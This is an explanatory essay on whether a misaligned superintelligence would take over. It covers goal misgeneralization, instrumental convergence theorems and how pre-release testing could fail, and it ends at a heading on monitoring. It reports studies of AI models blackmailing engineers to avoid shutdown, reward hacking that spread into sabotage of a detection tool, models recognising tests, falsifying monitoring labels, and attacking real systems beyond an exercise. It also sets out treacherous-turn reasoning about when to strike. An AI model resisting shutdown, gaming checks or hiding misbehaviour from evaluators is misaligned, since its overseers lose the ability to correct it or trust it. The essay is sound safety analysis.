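In a training level with three keys and ten chests, an agent whose goal is to open chests will collect all three keys and open three chests. An agent that values keys for their own sake will also collect all three, and will open chests as it runs into them. Both earn much the same reward, so training does little to favor one over the other. In a level with ten keys and three chests, the first agent will collect three keys, open every chest and stop, while the second will keep collecting keys it has no use for. The real agent behaved like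 the second, collecting keys and ignoring chests.

Researchers call it *goal misgeneralization* when an AI learns a goal that fits the training cases but departs from the intended goal elsewhere. MIRI thinks evolution did the same to humans. Natural selection selected only for passing on genes, but humans came to want things that used to go along with it, such as sweet and fatty food. Once people learned to manufacture junk food, eating what they wanted no longer reliably helped them pass on their genes. Goal misgeneralization is a form of "inner" alignment failure, which MIRI considers more fundamental than the "outer" kind.

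The obvious remedy is more varied training. If the designers had included levels with too many keys, the agent that hoarded them would have earned less reward. Thorstad therefore expects misgeneralization to become rarer and milder as developers train AIs on a wider range of situations. That is plausible for most situations, but developers can't train an AI in the one that matters most to the scenario, where it could really take over. They can only simulate that situation, and a capable AI may notice that it is in a simulation.

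### Does the goal have to be strange?

In a comment on Aaronson and Barak's essay, Yudkowsky objected to the idea that the scenario depends on an AI having one odd goal, as each of the agents above did. He imagined an AI that comes out of training with thousands of small desires and, once it learns to reflect on them, settles into a consistent way of ranking outcomes. Perhaps 90% of the desires are easy to satisfy, but the other 10% can always be satisfied further, up to the use of all the nearby galaxies. Yudkowsky thinks the best outcome such an AI could reach, by its own ranking, would almost never include humans living happily, because so few of the possible sets of desires lead to that result.

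He added that he is in the same position from a paperclip maximizer's point of view, because his desires, though rich, don't include paperclips. He wants galaxies full of beings who feel happiness and empathy, lead complicated lives and keep learning new things.

Barak answered that having a thousand strong goals is much the same as having one. He found the strength of the goals implausible. A goal that calls for using up galaxies is extraordinarily strong, and humanity has no goal like it. Most people would recoil from any purpose, however noble, that required all of the Earth's resources, let alone a galaxy's. If anything, people have over time come to care more about preserving species and habitats.

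He then guessed at two reasons why Yudkowsky might expect AIs to be different, and rejected both. The first was that AIs come out of an optimization procedure. Barak replied that deep learning succeeds because a system that optimizes one thing, such as predicting the next word, develops many other abilities along the way. The second was that AIs might predict the future well enough to be sure they would never need humans. Barak thinks the future is too uncertain for that, even for a superintelligence. He argued that an AI that wanted to last would have to manage its resources as Harvard manages its endowment, planning for centuries it can't foresee, and that it would be rash to destroy an intelligent species that might prove useful.

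Yudkowsky did not reply, but other readers did. One, posting as Paul, said an AI could keep its options open with small zoos or a bank of human DNA. Free humans might build a rival AI, so a cautious AI might not leave them free. Another, Jisk, complained that Barak had misread the comment, saying Yudkowsky had described a large number of mostly weak desires, a few of which happen to be strong, and that with so many desires a few strong ones are practically inevitable. Barak said he couldn't see why the exact mixture mattered, and that an AI whose goals might change would have even more reason to conserve. He had also asked why AIs with galaxies at their disposal would bother to kill the population of one planet, and whether we would destroy an island where *Homo erectus* still lived.

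Jisk's point can be illustrated with an AI that has 1,000 desires. If each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being insatiable, the probability of at least one insatiable desire would be 63%. If each had a one-in-a-hundred chance, the probability would be 99.996%. Even one would matter, because once the AI had satisfied its modest desires, it would put all its remaining resources toward the insatiable one.

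Nobody knows the real chance, and desires that come from the same training are not independent. A reader called Ilio made this objection with a classic puzzle. If you draw a chord of a circle "at random", the probability that it is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle depends on what "at random" means. Shion Arita, another reader, doubted that insatiable desires would be common. Humans may have them because natural selection favours creatures that spread, but AI training doesn't obviously favour spreading.

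Yudkowsky was right that the goal need not be simple, though it does have to be strong, as Barak argued. Barak's appeal to caution is less convincing. Caution gives an AI a reason to keep the option of having humans around, but the AI could do that without letting them live as they please.

### How wrong the goals would have to be

An AI with an insatiable desire might still leave people alone, if it also cared enough about not harming them. Thorstad makes the useful point that "misaligned" covers everything from the trivial to the catastrophic. An AI that valued people's drinking green tea slightly too much would be misaligned, and nobody would need to worry about it. The scenario requires misalignment of one of two much more serious kinds:

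- *Catastrophic underweighting*: the AI cares far too little about whether humans lose control of their future.
- *Rapid swamping*: the AI cares about something else so much that an achievable amount of it outweighs the harm of disempowering humans.

Suppose an AI counts the disempowerment of humanity as a loss of 1,000 points and could gain at most 10 points by seizing power. It would leave humans in charge. Underweighting occurs if training goes wrong and the AI counts the loss as only 1 point, so the gain outweighs it. Swamping occurs if the AI still counts the loss as 1,000 points but likes paperclips so much that the ones it could make by seizing power are worth 10,000.

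The example also shows how the same goals can become more dangerous as an AI gains power. If the AI values each extra star system it controls at 1 point, and humans stand in the way, it will respect them as long as it can reach fewer than a thousand systems. The insatiable desires Yudkowsky describes matter here because the possible gain keeps growing while the penalty stays the same. An AI that refused to disempower people however much it stood to gain would not have this problem.

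Thorstad sees no good reason to expect either kind of misalignment. The usual examples involve very simple systems, like the agents with the tomatoes and the keys. Russell's cancer story was frightening when people imagined having to write an AI's goal as a bare formula, but language models understand what people mean. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, which was far from the best model available, what it would do as a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible. It listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours, it refused and said its purpose would be to save lives and reduce suffering. Aaronson had similarly observed in the comments in 2023 that some aspects of alignment get easier as models improve, because you can tell a model how to behave and it understands you, though he added that failures also become more harmful.

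This answers the worry that an AI would take its instructions too literally. It does much less to address goal misgeneralization, because an AI can understand what people want without wanting it too. MIRI notes that an AI can give its developers the answers they want on an ethics test without having human values. A model that cares about people would give GPT-4o's answer, but so would a model that has only learned what people like to hear.

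Some models have acted against values they could explain well. In a 2025 study by Anthropic, models from several companies played an assistant in fictional ethical dilemmas, and some blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. In one version, Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time, though it could surely have explained why blackmail is wrong.

### What experiments show about training

Two experiments from 2025 suggest that a narrow lesson can change an AI's behaviour much more widely than its developers intend.

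Betley and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant put security holes in a program without telling the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as that AIs should enslave humans, whereas the original model never did. The broad misbehaviour did not appear in a control version that used the same code but had the users ask for insecure code for a computer security class. The model trained on the original examples had apparently picked up something closer to ill will than to a habit of writing bad code.

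MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar effect in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, using ordinary coding exercises from the company's own training. They first gave a model documents that described ways to cheat, such as making a program exit early so that the automatic tests count as passed. Then they trained it on exercises where such cheating works. This kind of cheating, like the robot's trick with the bucket, is called *reward hacking*. As the model learned to cheat, it also behaved worse on tests unrelated to cheating. When the researchers asked it to work on a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the tool 12% of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting removed most of the wider misbehaviour, although the model still cheated.

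So a small mistake in the reward can change how an AI behaves in general, which makes the tomato robot a more serious example than it might seem. But perhaps training an AI to behave well in one area can also improve its behavior in others.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) revisited the previous year's blackmail dilemmas. The team thought the models had misbehaved mainly because of what they had read. According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026), the team blamed internet text, including science fiction, that portrays AI as evil and bent on preserving itself. If they are right, an AI can learn bad goals by imitation as well as from rewards.

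The researchers compared several kinds of extra training. *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, a summary of the work, gives these results for a test that tempts a model to commit blackmail:

| Extra training | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of good behaviour | 15% |
| The same examples, with the ethical reasoning behind them | 3% |

Another training set contained conversations in which a user, not the AI, faces a hard ethical choice and the AI gives advice. Three million tokens of these conversations (a token is a word or part of a word) worked as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios that resembled the test. Training on those scenarios also failed to improve the models' behaviour in separate audits. Training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why) helped too, as did training on stories about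 AIs that behave well. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a version of the report for general readers, adds that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail evaluation.

A perfect score on a test that the company has worked on for a year is weaker evidence than it sounds, and Anthropic's own researchers have not claimed that the problem is solved. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The experiments used different models, methods and tests, so they can't show that bad lessons spread more widely than good ones. They do support the claim that developers can't yet predict how far a lesson will spread, and the scenario relies on this weakness.

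Capable models may fail through incoherence rather than by pursuing a wrong goal. Hägele and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, had models attempt the same tasks many times and split their errors into bias, the consistent mistakes one would expect from a model pursuing a wrong goal, and incoherence, mistakes that vary from one attempt to the next. The longer the models reasoned, the larger the incoherent share became. Larger models were more coherent on easy tasks, but not reliably so on hard ones. The researchers concluded that future AI disasters may look more like industrial accidents than like the work of a paperclip maximizer.

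If this holds for much stronger AIs, it weakens the scenario's picture of a superintelligence that plans for years toward one goal. But it may not hold, because an AI that often loses track of what it is doing can't run a long project, and companies are working hard to build AIs that can. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, also deny that an AI needs a perfectly consistent goal to be dangerous. They consider an AI guided by many competing rules of thumb, each active only in some contexts, and argue that it would probably still learn to plan, since planning helps solve many kinds of problems. An AI that can plan can also recognize that power is useful. Many humans would take control of the world if they safely could, even though their goals aren't consistent.

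### Is misalignment staying within bounds?

In July 2026, three years after his exchange with Yudkowsky, Barak, who now works at OpenAI, returned to the subject in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (Barak, 2026). He described the misalignment of current models as "bounded". When a model fails at a task, the failure is related to the task. The model may follow the instructions literally but miss their point, or it may try so hard to finish that it breaks rules any sensible person would have kept. It generally doesn't pretend to do the task while secretly working toward some long-term goal of its own.

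Barak argues that current models can already carry out long plans, so if scheming came automatically with that ability, signs of it should have appeared by now. His example is an OpenAI model that refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry, and whose reasoning took up 125 pages even in summary. He can't rule out that scheming will emerge in stronger models, or that today's models hide it well. He also doesn't define "bounded" precisely or claim to have proved that most failures are bounded.

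Evan Hubinger (2025), who works on alignment at Anthropic, also writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that he considers most current language models pretty well aligned. He would find it a close call whether to trust the considered values of Claude 3 Opus or those of an average human, and would probably pick Claude. But he remains very worried about future models.

Misalignment with a bounded aim can still cause serious harm. Lindsey reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. In a set of case studies from July 2026, listed on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, frontier models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified the labels used to monitor other AIs. Such behaviour doesn't refute Barak, because an AI that hides a forbidden shortcut may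 only be trying to get its task done. Barak himself says that bounded misalignment could do extreme damage when the stakes are high, for example when AIs develop their own successors.

For that case he proposes a simple model in which the AI that does the research is one continuously changing system, Agent(t), whose degree of misalignment at time t is M(t). As each version helps to build the next, M changes at some rate, dM/dt. This rate would be exactly zero only by a remarkable coincidence, so misalignment will either shrink or grow.

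Barak gives no equation, but in the simplest one M changes by a fixed proportion with each generation. If each generation of AI is 10% less misaligned than the one before, about 35% of the original misalignment is left after ten generations, but if each is 10% more misaligned, it grows to about 2.6 times the original. A small difference in the quality of alignment work can therefore determine whether misalignment shrinks or grows, and a fast intelligence explosion would produce all ten generations in a short time.

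The model is crude, as Barak admits, because misalignment has several dimensions and can shrink in one while growing in another. It can also switch between growing and shrinking over time. Even if misalignment shrinks, that may not be enough if the AI's power grows faster than misalignment falls.

Barak is optimistic that developers can reduce misalignment, and thinks this will take investment and careful execution more than new discoveries. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) offers some support. In the study, AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 devised training methods to counter ten known failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods significantly reduced all ten, and the improvement carried over to tests the agents had not trained for and to models up to 4.7 times as large. These methods also beat those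 of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

However, public benchmarks already measure all ten of these failures. No benchmark can directly measure how much an AI would mind disempowering humanity if it had the chance, which is what matters in Thorstad's analysis.

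## Why very different goals could all lead to seeking power

The third claim in the chain is that an AI with the wrong final goals would seek power and resources, whatever those goals were. It rests on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same instrumental goals. If that is right, we could predict a conflict between humans and a misaligned superintelligence without knowing what the superintelligence wants.

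### Goals that help with almost everything

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Omohundro (2007) began with a robot that only plays chess. He argued that without special precautions, it would resist being turned off, try to break into other machines to copy itself, and try to acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. It would do so even though nobody had programmed it to. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" because a goal-seeking AI will have them unless its designers explicitly counteract them.

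*The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) later gave a one-line reason for each drive. For example, a chess-playing robot should try to stay on because it can't play chess while it is off. Omohundro's nine-year-old nephew understood this easily, though adults at some of his lectures had angrily shouted objections.

Bostrom gave the idea its standard form in 2012, in *The Superintelligent Will*. Some instrumental goals, he wrote, would improve an agent's chances for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Bostrom named the first five goals below, and the sixth is Omohundro's. For a paperclip maximizer, the reasons would be:

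- Survival: an AI that no longer exists makes no paperclips.
- Keeping its final goal: an AI that came to want staples would make fewer paperclips.
- Greater intelligence: a cleverer AI finds better ways to make paperclips.
- Better technology: better machines get more paperclips out of the same steel.
- Resources: steel, energy, money and computers are all useful for making paperclips.
- Copies of itself: each copy is another worker with the same goal.

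Tarsney (2025) points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that most of these are forms of power, if power means the ability to affect what happens. An agent can affect very little if it no longer exists, knows little or has few resources.

Omohundro allowed for exceptions, such as a system whose goal is to turn itself off, but thought them irrelevant to most real systems. He also saw no evidence that giving AIs good goals is extremely hard, but warned that simple proposals tend to bring back the same behaviour in a more complicated form.

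Philosophers dispute the second item on the list. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. An agent is instrumentally irrational if it fails to take the means to a goal it has, so an agent that has dropped a goal isn't irrational for no longer pursuing it. But Bostrom's original point still applies, because a paperclip maximizer would still have its goal when deciding whether to drop it.

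### A theorem about keeping options open

These arguments are informal, and critics suspected that people were projecting human ambition onto machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) set out to settle the matter mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

In their model, the world has a finite number of *states*. At each step the agent takes an action, which moves it to another state or leaves it where it is. A *reward function* gives every state a number, which the agent collects whenever it is in that state. Later rewards count for less. If the discount rate γ (gamma) is 0.9, a reward one step away is worth 90% of its full value, and a reward two steps away is worth 81%. An optimal agent chooses the actions that earn the highest discounted total.

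Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

power of s = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the highest total reward the agent can earn starting from state s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s now, because the agent can no longer affect it. The fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

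Suppose the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1. An agent in a shutdown state stays there forever and collects the same reward r at every step. Its total is r/(1 − γ), which the formula converts back to r, so its power is 0.5, the average value of r. An agent that can move to either of two lasting states will pick the one with the higher reward, which is 0.67 on average. With ten lasting states to choose from, the power is 0.91.

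The main theorem concerns which choices are best under most reward functions. Suppose a robot faces two doors, the left leading to one lasting state and the right to two. If the rewards for the three states are 3, 2 and 1, there are six ways to assign them. The left door is best in the two cases where its state gets the 3, and the right door is best in the other four. The general proof also works by rearranging rewards. Whenever the left door is best, swapping its state's reward with that of a state on the right makes the right door best, so the left door can't be best in more cases than the right.

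If the robot can reach ten lasting outcomes, one of which is shutdown, and tries to maximize its long-run average reward, it will head for the outcome with the highest reward. Of all the ways to assign ten different rewards to these outcomes, one in ten gives shutdown the highest. In the rest, the robot does better by staying on. With a thousand outcomes, shutdown would be best in one case in a thousand.

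Turner and colleagues apply this to the video game Pac-Man. If a ghost catches the player, the game stops in a single final state, while a surviving player can reach thousands of others. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most are very different from the game's real scoring.

The result depends on foresight, because an agent with γ = 0 cares only about the next step and gains nothing by keeping its options open. The theorem also covers only optimal agents in finite worlds that they can observe completely, and no real AI meets those conditions. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to carry over, but they only conjecture that far-sighted agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

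### Which kind of power?

Tarsney examined how much remains true under weaker assumptions. He assumes only that the agent ranks final outcomes in some way and chooses what it expects to work out best, not that it collects rewards step by step. He counts an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities for outcomes.

If one position offers everything another does and more, an agent with randomly chosen goals will more likely than not prefer the first. If the first position would improve the agent's chances of achieving any goal, the agent will almost certainly prefer it. Having more money or energy comes close to helping with every goal.

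Most real choices make some options available and remove others, and then it may be impossible to say which choice gives more power. Tarsney proves this with an example, described here for ten outcomes. One button lets the agent rule out a single outcome, and chance then picks evenly among the other nine. A second button lets the agent favour a single outcome, which then has a 25% chance, while each of the rest has about 8%. An agent that dreads one outcome and likes all the others will press the first button. An agent that wants only one outcome will press the second, which gives it a 25% chance of success instead of 11%. We therefore can't predict which button an agent would choose without knowing something about its goals.

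The difficulty disappears for an agent that could gain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome it likes, because nothing could serve its goals better, whatever they are. Instrumental convergence is therefore a better guide to a superintelligence that could take over the world than to an AI that has to live among many rivals of similar strength. Tarsney observes that seeking power among rivals is risky and means giving up other things an agent might want, such as a quiet life.

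This result supports the scenario only if such a superintelligence can exist. Even then, an AI might not seek power if it is nearly satisfied with what it has or if seeking power would require large risks.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Thorstad argues that discussions of instrumental convergence slide between three claims:

1. Power would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals.
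2. A wide range of intelligent agents would pursue power.
3. They would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

The scenario depends on the third, but most arguments establish only the first. Thorstad grants that money would help with many of his goals, but says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Most people seek some money, few would rob a bank for it, and hardly any try to rule the world.

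Thorstad then raises three objections to the theorem. One is that Turner and colleagues prove a result about avoiding shutdown, whereas the scenario requires AIs that disempower humanity. They define power as being well placed to achieve one's goals, and seeking power in that sense need not involve disempowering humanity. An agent whose goal is to save the whales would seek to be well placed to save whales. This criticism is fair, because Turner and colleagues left the step from avoiding shutdown to seizing resources as a conjecture.

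Another objection is that, if the argument were right, the danger would be absurdly easy to remove. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent does things like count sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. Suppose Dreamland has 91 lasting states in the ten-outcome example, which brings the total to 100. If the rewards are random, the best outcome is in Dreamland 91% of the time, so the theorem's logic implies that most agents would go there and stay.

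A defender of the theorem could accept this, but would then have to accept that we could make AIs harmless by telling them about Dreamland. A more natural reply is that a clever AI would see 91 ways of counting sheep as much the same thing. Thorstad has some sympathy for that reply, but it also undermines the original argument. If many similar states should count as roughly one, we can no longer infer what an AI would prefer from the number of states.

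Dreamland makes it hard to read the one-in-ten figure as a probability, because the figure depends on how someone divided the world into outcomes, and there is no natural way to divide it. One can reply that the things an active AI could do in the world really differ from each other, and that AIs will care about those differences because people train them to do useful work. The reply is reasonable, but it assumes something about what AIs want, which the theorem was supposed to make unnecessary.

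Thorstad's last objection is that most ways of shuffling an agent's values may be irrelevant to which values the agent is likely to have. He imagines meeting an old lady who needs help crossing the street. He values helping her at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. If someone shuffled these numbers at random, one of the crimes would have the highest value three times in four. But his upbringing didn't make every arrangement equally likely, so this doesn't show that he was lucky to become someone who helps. Training may likewise make some goals far more likely than others.

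This is the most damaging of the three, though it doesn't show that AIs will turn out well. It means the outcome depends on what training does, and the evidence on that is mixed.

### What random desires would lead to

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that the desires of a superintelligence, which he calls Sia, are drawn at random, and still finds the case for convergence weak. He assumes that no possible world is more likely to please Sia than any other, that she is as likely to like a world as to dislike it by the same amount, and that her opinions of different worlds are independent.

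Under these assumptions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two options in a one-off decision. When she has three or more options, some biases appear. She is more likely to choose an option whose result is fairly certain, because a certain result can be extremely good by her standards, whereas a gamble averages good and bad worlds together. In one of Gallow's illustrations, she picks the three options with probabilities of 38%, 33% and 29%.

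Gallow also finds that Sia would be biased toward preserving her desires and toward choices that leave her more choices later. He finds no bias toward survival, greater intelligence or resources. If Sia's presence would greatly disrupt the world, her staying alive might even leave more to chance than her dying.

This result is compatible with the theorem. In the ten-outcome example, a random agent is as likely to prefer shutdown to any particular alternative as the reverse, as Gallow says, but it avoids shutdown nine times in ten because there are nine alternatives. The disagreement is over whether this count predicts anything, and Gallow doubts that a bias toward having more choices later amounts to a bias toward power in the ordinary sense.

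Gallow's third assumption is hard to accept, because an AI that likes a world with a million paperclips will surely also like one with a million and one. If its desires follow a pattern like this, the same steel and electricity would help it reach many of the worlds it likes, so resources would be more attractive to it than they are to Sia. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung instead object that most of Gallow's paper deals with one-off decisions, while an AI that seeks power would do so over many steps, gathering resources first and using them later.

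Gallow is more persuasive about the drawbacks of seeking power. Being a billionaire would help him, but he doesn't try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. Similarly, an AI whose only goal is to fetch someone a quart of milk as soon as possible shouldn't stop to build up resources. People sometimes reply that seeking power would have few drawbacks for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply already assumes something about Sia's desires.

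### How much power is enough?

*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (Sharadin, 2024) argues, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung summarise it, that an AI has reason to seek extreme power only if doing so serves its goal better than the alternatives, such as seeking a moderate amount of power. An AI might also do better by working on its goal directly than by first taking over the world.

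Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that whether an AI would seek power depends on its goal. Controlling a planet would do little for someone who wants to have fun tonight, but a goal such as maximizing pleasure has no limit in space or time, so more power always helps with it. They expect companies to build AIs with open-ended goals because such AIs are useful. They add that an AI able to do many things at once doesn't have to choose between working on its goal and gaining power, just as people who need water to survive also look after their health.

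Even a paperclip maximizer, with its open-ended goal, would not necessarily take everything by force. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) considers an AI that needs zinc for paperclips and gives no weight to human welfare. The AI gains more from stealing the zinc than from trading for it if theft goes unpunished, but it will buy the zinc if humans can and will punish theft severely enough. An AI that seeks resources is dangerous mainly when the threat of punishment no longer deters it.

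### Arguments that don't count goals

Much of the criticism above concerns drawing an AI's goals at random, so some defenders of instrumental convergence argue from how developers select AIs. Developers select AIs that can get hard things done, and an AI that gives up at the first obstacle is a poor product. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that this applies even to their AI guided by rules of thumb. Training keeps the rules that help the AI succeed, and those may include rules for gaining resources, keeping options open and getting around obstacles.

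This is a better reason to expect some power-seeking than any count of reward functions. But the same process can also select against it. Companies don't want agents that spend without permission or refuse to stop, and they penalise such behaviour when they notice it, but they may not always notice.

*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) describes a 2023 extension of the theorem by Krakovna and Kramar that applies more closely to trained systems because it considers only goals that fit an AI's training. They argue that an agent that learns one of these goals is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. This partly answers Thorstad's complaint about shuffled values, though it is still a mathematical argument and not an observation of real AIs.

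Clark himself tries to do without any distribution over goals. He considers an AI that has a goal which takes time to achieve, and humans who can override it. An override would cost the AI part of its goal, so the possibility of one lowers what the AI can expect to achieve:

expected loss = probability of an override × average loss if it happens

Suppose an AI expects to make a million paperclips, but there is a 10% chance that people will stop it halfway. Its expected loss is 50,000 paperclips. Reducing the chance to 1% would cut that loss to 5,000, so the AI would give up to 45,000 paperclips to do it. The same reasoning applies to an AI that makes vaccines or calculates digits of pi, and it doesn't require knowing how common each goal is.

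The argument applies only if the AI regards its goal as settled and sees no value in correction. If it thought people might stop it for a good reason, such as a mistake it had overlooked, an override could help it. Clark also assumes that the goal doesn't depend on the survival and welfare of the people who can override the AI. He admits that researchers disagree about how often real AIs would regard their goals as settled. The main proposals for designing AIs that accept shutdown try to violate one of these assumptions or another that the argument needs.

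Even when the conditions hold, the AI may have no good way to make an override less likely. If it does, it could make itself indispensable, influence its overseers, get rid of them, or obey so well that nobody wants to stop it. The best option for the AI depends on the drawbacks of each. Clark concedes to Gallow that knowing the direction of an incentive, but not its size, isn't enough to make a prediction.

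The argument also applies, in a milder form, to an AI that truly cares about human welfare. Such an AI has no reason to kill anyone, since that would defeat its own goal. It might still prevent anyone from ever using the override, for instance by influencing the few people who hold it, because the harm to them would be very small compared with the welfare of billions. Humans would then lose control without going extinct, even though the AI never intended to hurt them.

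### Do language models try to preserve themselves?

The best-known experiment on this question is Anthropic's 2025 blackmail study. Each of its 16 models handled email at a fictional firm and had a harmless business goal. The model learned from the emails that the firm was changing direction, that an executive planned to shut the model down that afternoon, and that the executive was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

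Those percentages don't measure how often AIs blackmail people in ordinary use, because the researchers put the threat and the compromising secret next to each other and left the model few other ways to save itself. The model may simply have been continuing the scenario like one of the many thrillers in its training data.

The models' own remarks about the set-up complicate that explanation. In a variant where researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real, it blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real and 6.5% of the runs where it concluded it was being tested. One would expect the opposite if it had only been playing along with an obvious fiction. But a model's written reasoning may not match what goes on inside it, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note about such experiments. The gap between the two rates also makes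 good results harder to trust, because a model that behaves well may have noticed the test.

In another variant, which bears more directly on instrumental convergence, the researchers removed the conflict over goals and told the model that its replacement would share its goal. A model that valued survival only as a means to its goal should then have had much less reason to fight for it, because its successor would carry on the work. Models from nearly all the developers still attempted blackmail. They may have valued survival for its own sake or, as Anthropic's researchers later suspected, copied what threatened characters do in fiction. Either way, the result is poor evidence that the models had worked out Omohundro's argument.

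In 2026 experiments, extra training that taught Claude the reasons for good behaviour made blackmail rare. This is further evidence that a model can pursue goals competently without resisting shutdown, at least in tests like these.

Evidence from outside role-play is less dramatic but harder to dismiss. The real incidents in which AI systems attacked other people's computers, or covered up actions they were not allowed to take, happened during ordinary work. An AI that breaks into a system to finish a task is pursuing access as an instrumental goal, and one that hides what it did is protecting itself from interference. These cases support Thorstad's second claim for small amounts of power over short periods. They don't show whether any of these systems would have sought control over humanity, since none had a realistic chance of getting it.

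## Which safeguards stand in the way and how they could fail

A superintelligence with the wrong goals and good reasons to seek power would still start out in a data centre that someone owns. Developers can test a model before they release it, monitor it while it works and switch it off, and governments can restrict what developers build. The fourth claim in the chain is that all four safeguards fail and nothing else people do stops the superintelligence.

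*Loss of Oversight*, a 2026 report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues that draws on 25 interviews with experts, also counts accident investigation as part of overseeing AI. Flying is safe in large part because engineers study each crash and change the next aircraft. Nobody could investigate human extinction, so the other safeguards have to prevent it without the help of investigation.

### Tests before release

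Developers test a model by putting it in situations where it could misbehave and watching what it does. These tests are useful only if the model behaves the same way when the stakes are real. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described how that assumption could fail. A misaligned AI that understands its position will cooperate while it is weak, since people would otherwise retrain it or shut it down. Once it is too strong for anyone to stop, it pursues its own goal instead. Bostrom called this the *treacherous turn*.

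Suppose a takeover is worth 1,000 points to such an AI and a failed attempt is worth nothing. An attempt today has a 1% chance of succeeding, so it is worth 10 points. An attempt in a year would have a 50% chance and be worth 500, so the AI waits. While it waits, its record looks just like that of an AI that wants what its developers want. Bostrom thought a good record could lead people to conclude that smarter systems are safer because they cause fewer accidents, and to stop listening to anyone who disagreed.

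The same arithmetic can work in humans' favour. Developers replace their models every few months, and the next model may have different goals. If the AI is 99% sure that it will be replaced within the year, waiting is worth only 5 points. Trying now is worth more, even though the attempt will almost certainly fail where people can see it.

The better a misaligned AI can hide its misalignment, the less a clean test result should reassure people. Suppose developers think there is a 20% chance that a new model is only pretending to be well behaved. If a pretending model never gives itself away, the chance is still 20% after a thousand clean tests. If it has an independent 30% chance of giving itself away in each test, ten clean tests bring the chance that the model is pretending below 1%.

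To fake good behaviour only during tests, a model has to recognise them, and current models often suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in December 2026 that in 96% of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its thoughts.

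A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that possibility. Anthropic has a stricter measure, for which investigators use tools that read the model's internal activity and a judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2 reached that score, compared with 32–36% for three earlier Claude models. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should behave the same way whether or not it suspects a test. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how the suspicion changed the model's behaviour, so outsiders can't tell how far to discount the good results.

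A model can also behave worse when it suspects it is being tested. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an exercise in which AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. AISI had left internet access on, as it usually did at the time, and the safeguards that normally stop the model from hacking were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations.

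Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in simulation for AISI. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this incident and three others from the same summer to poor operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

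This was not a treacherous turn, because a scheming AI would have behaved well in anything it took for a test. But it does make test results harder to interpret, because developers may want to excuse bad behaviour by saying the model thought the situation wasn't real. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators not to accept that excuse.

### Monitoring in use

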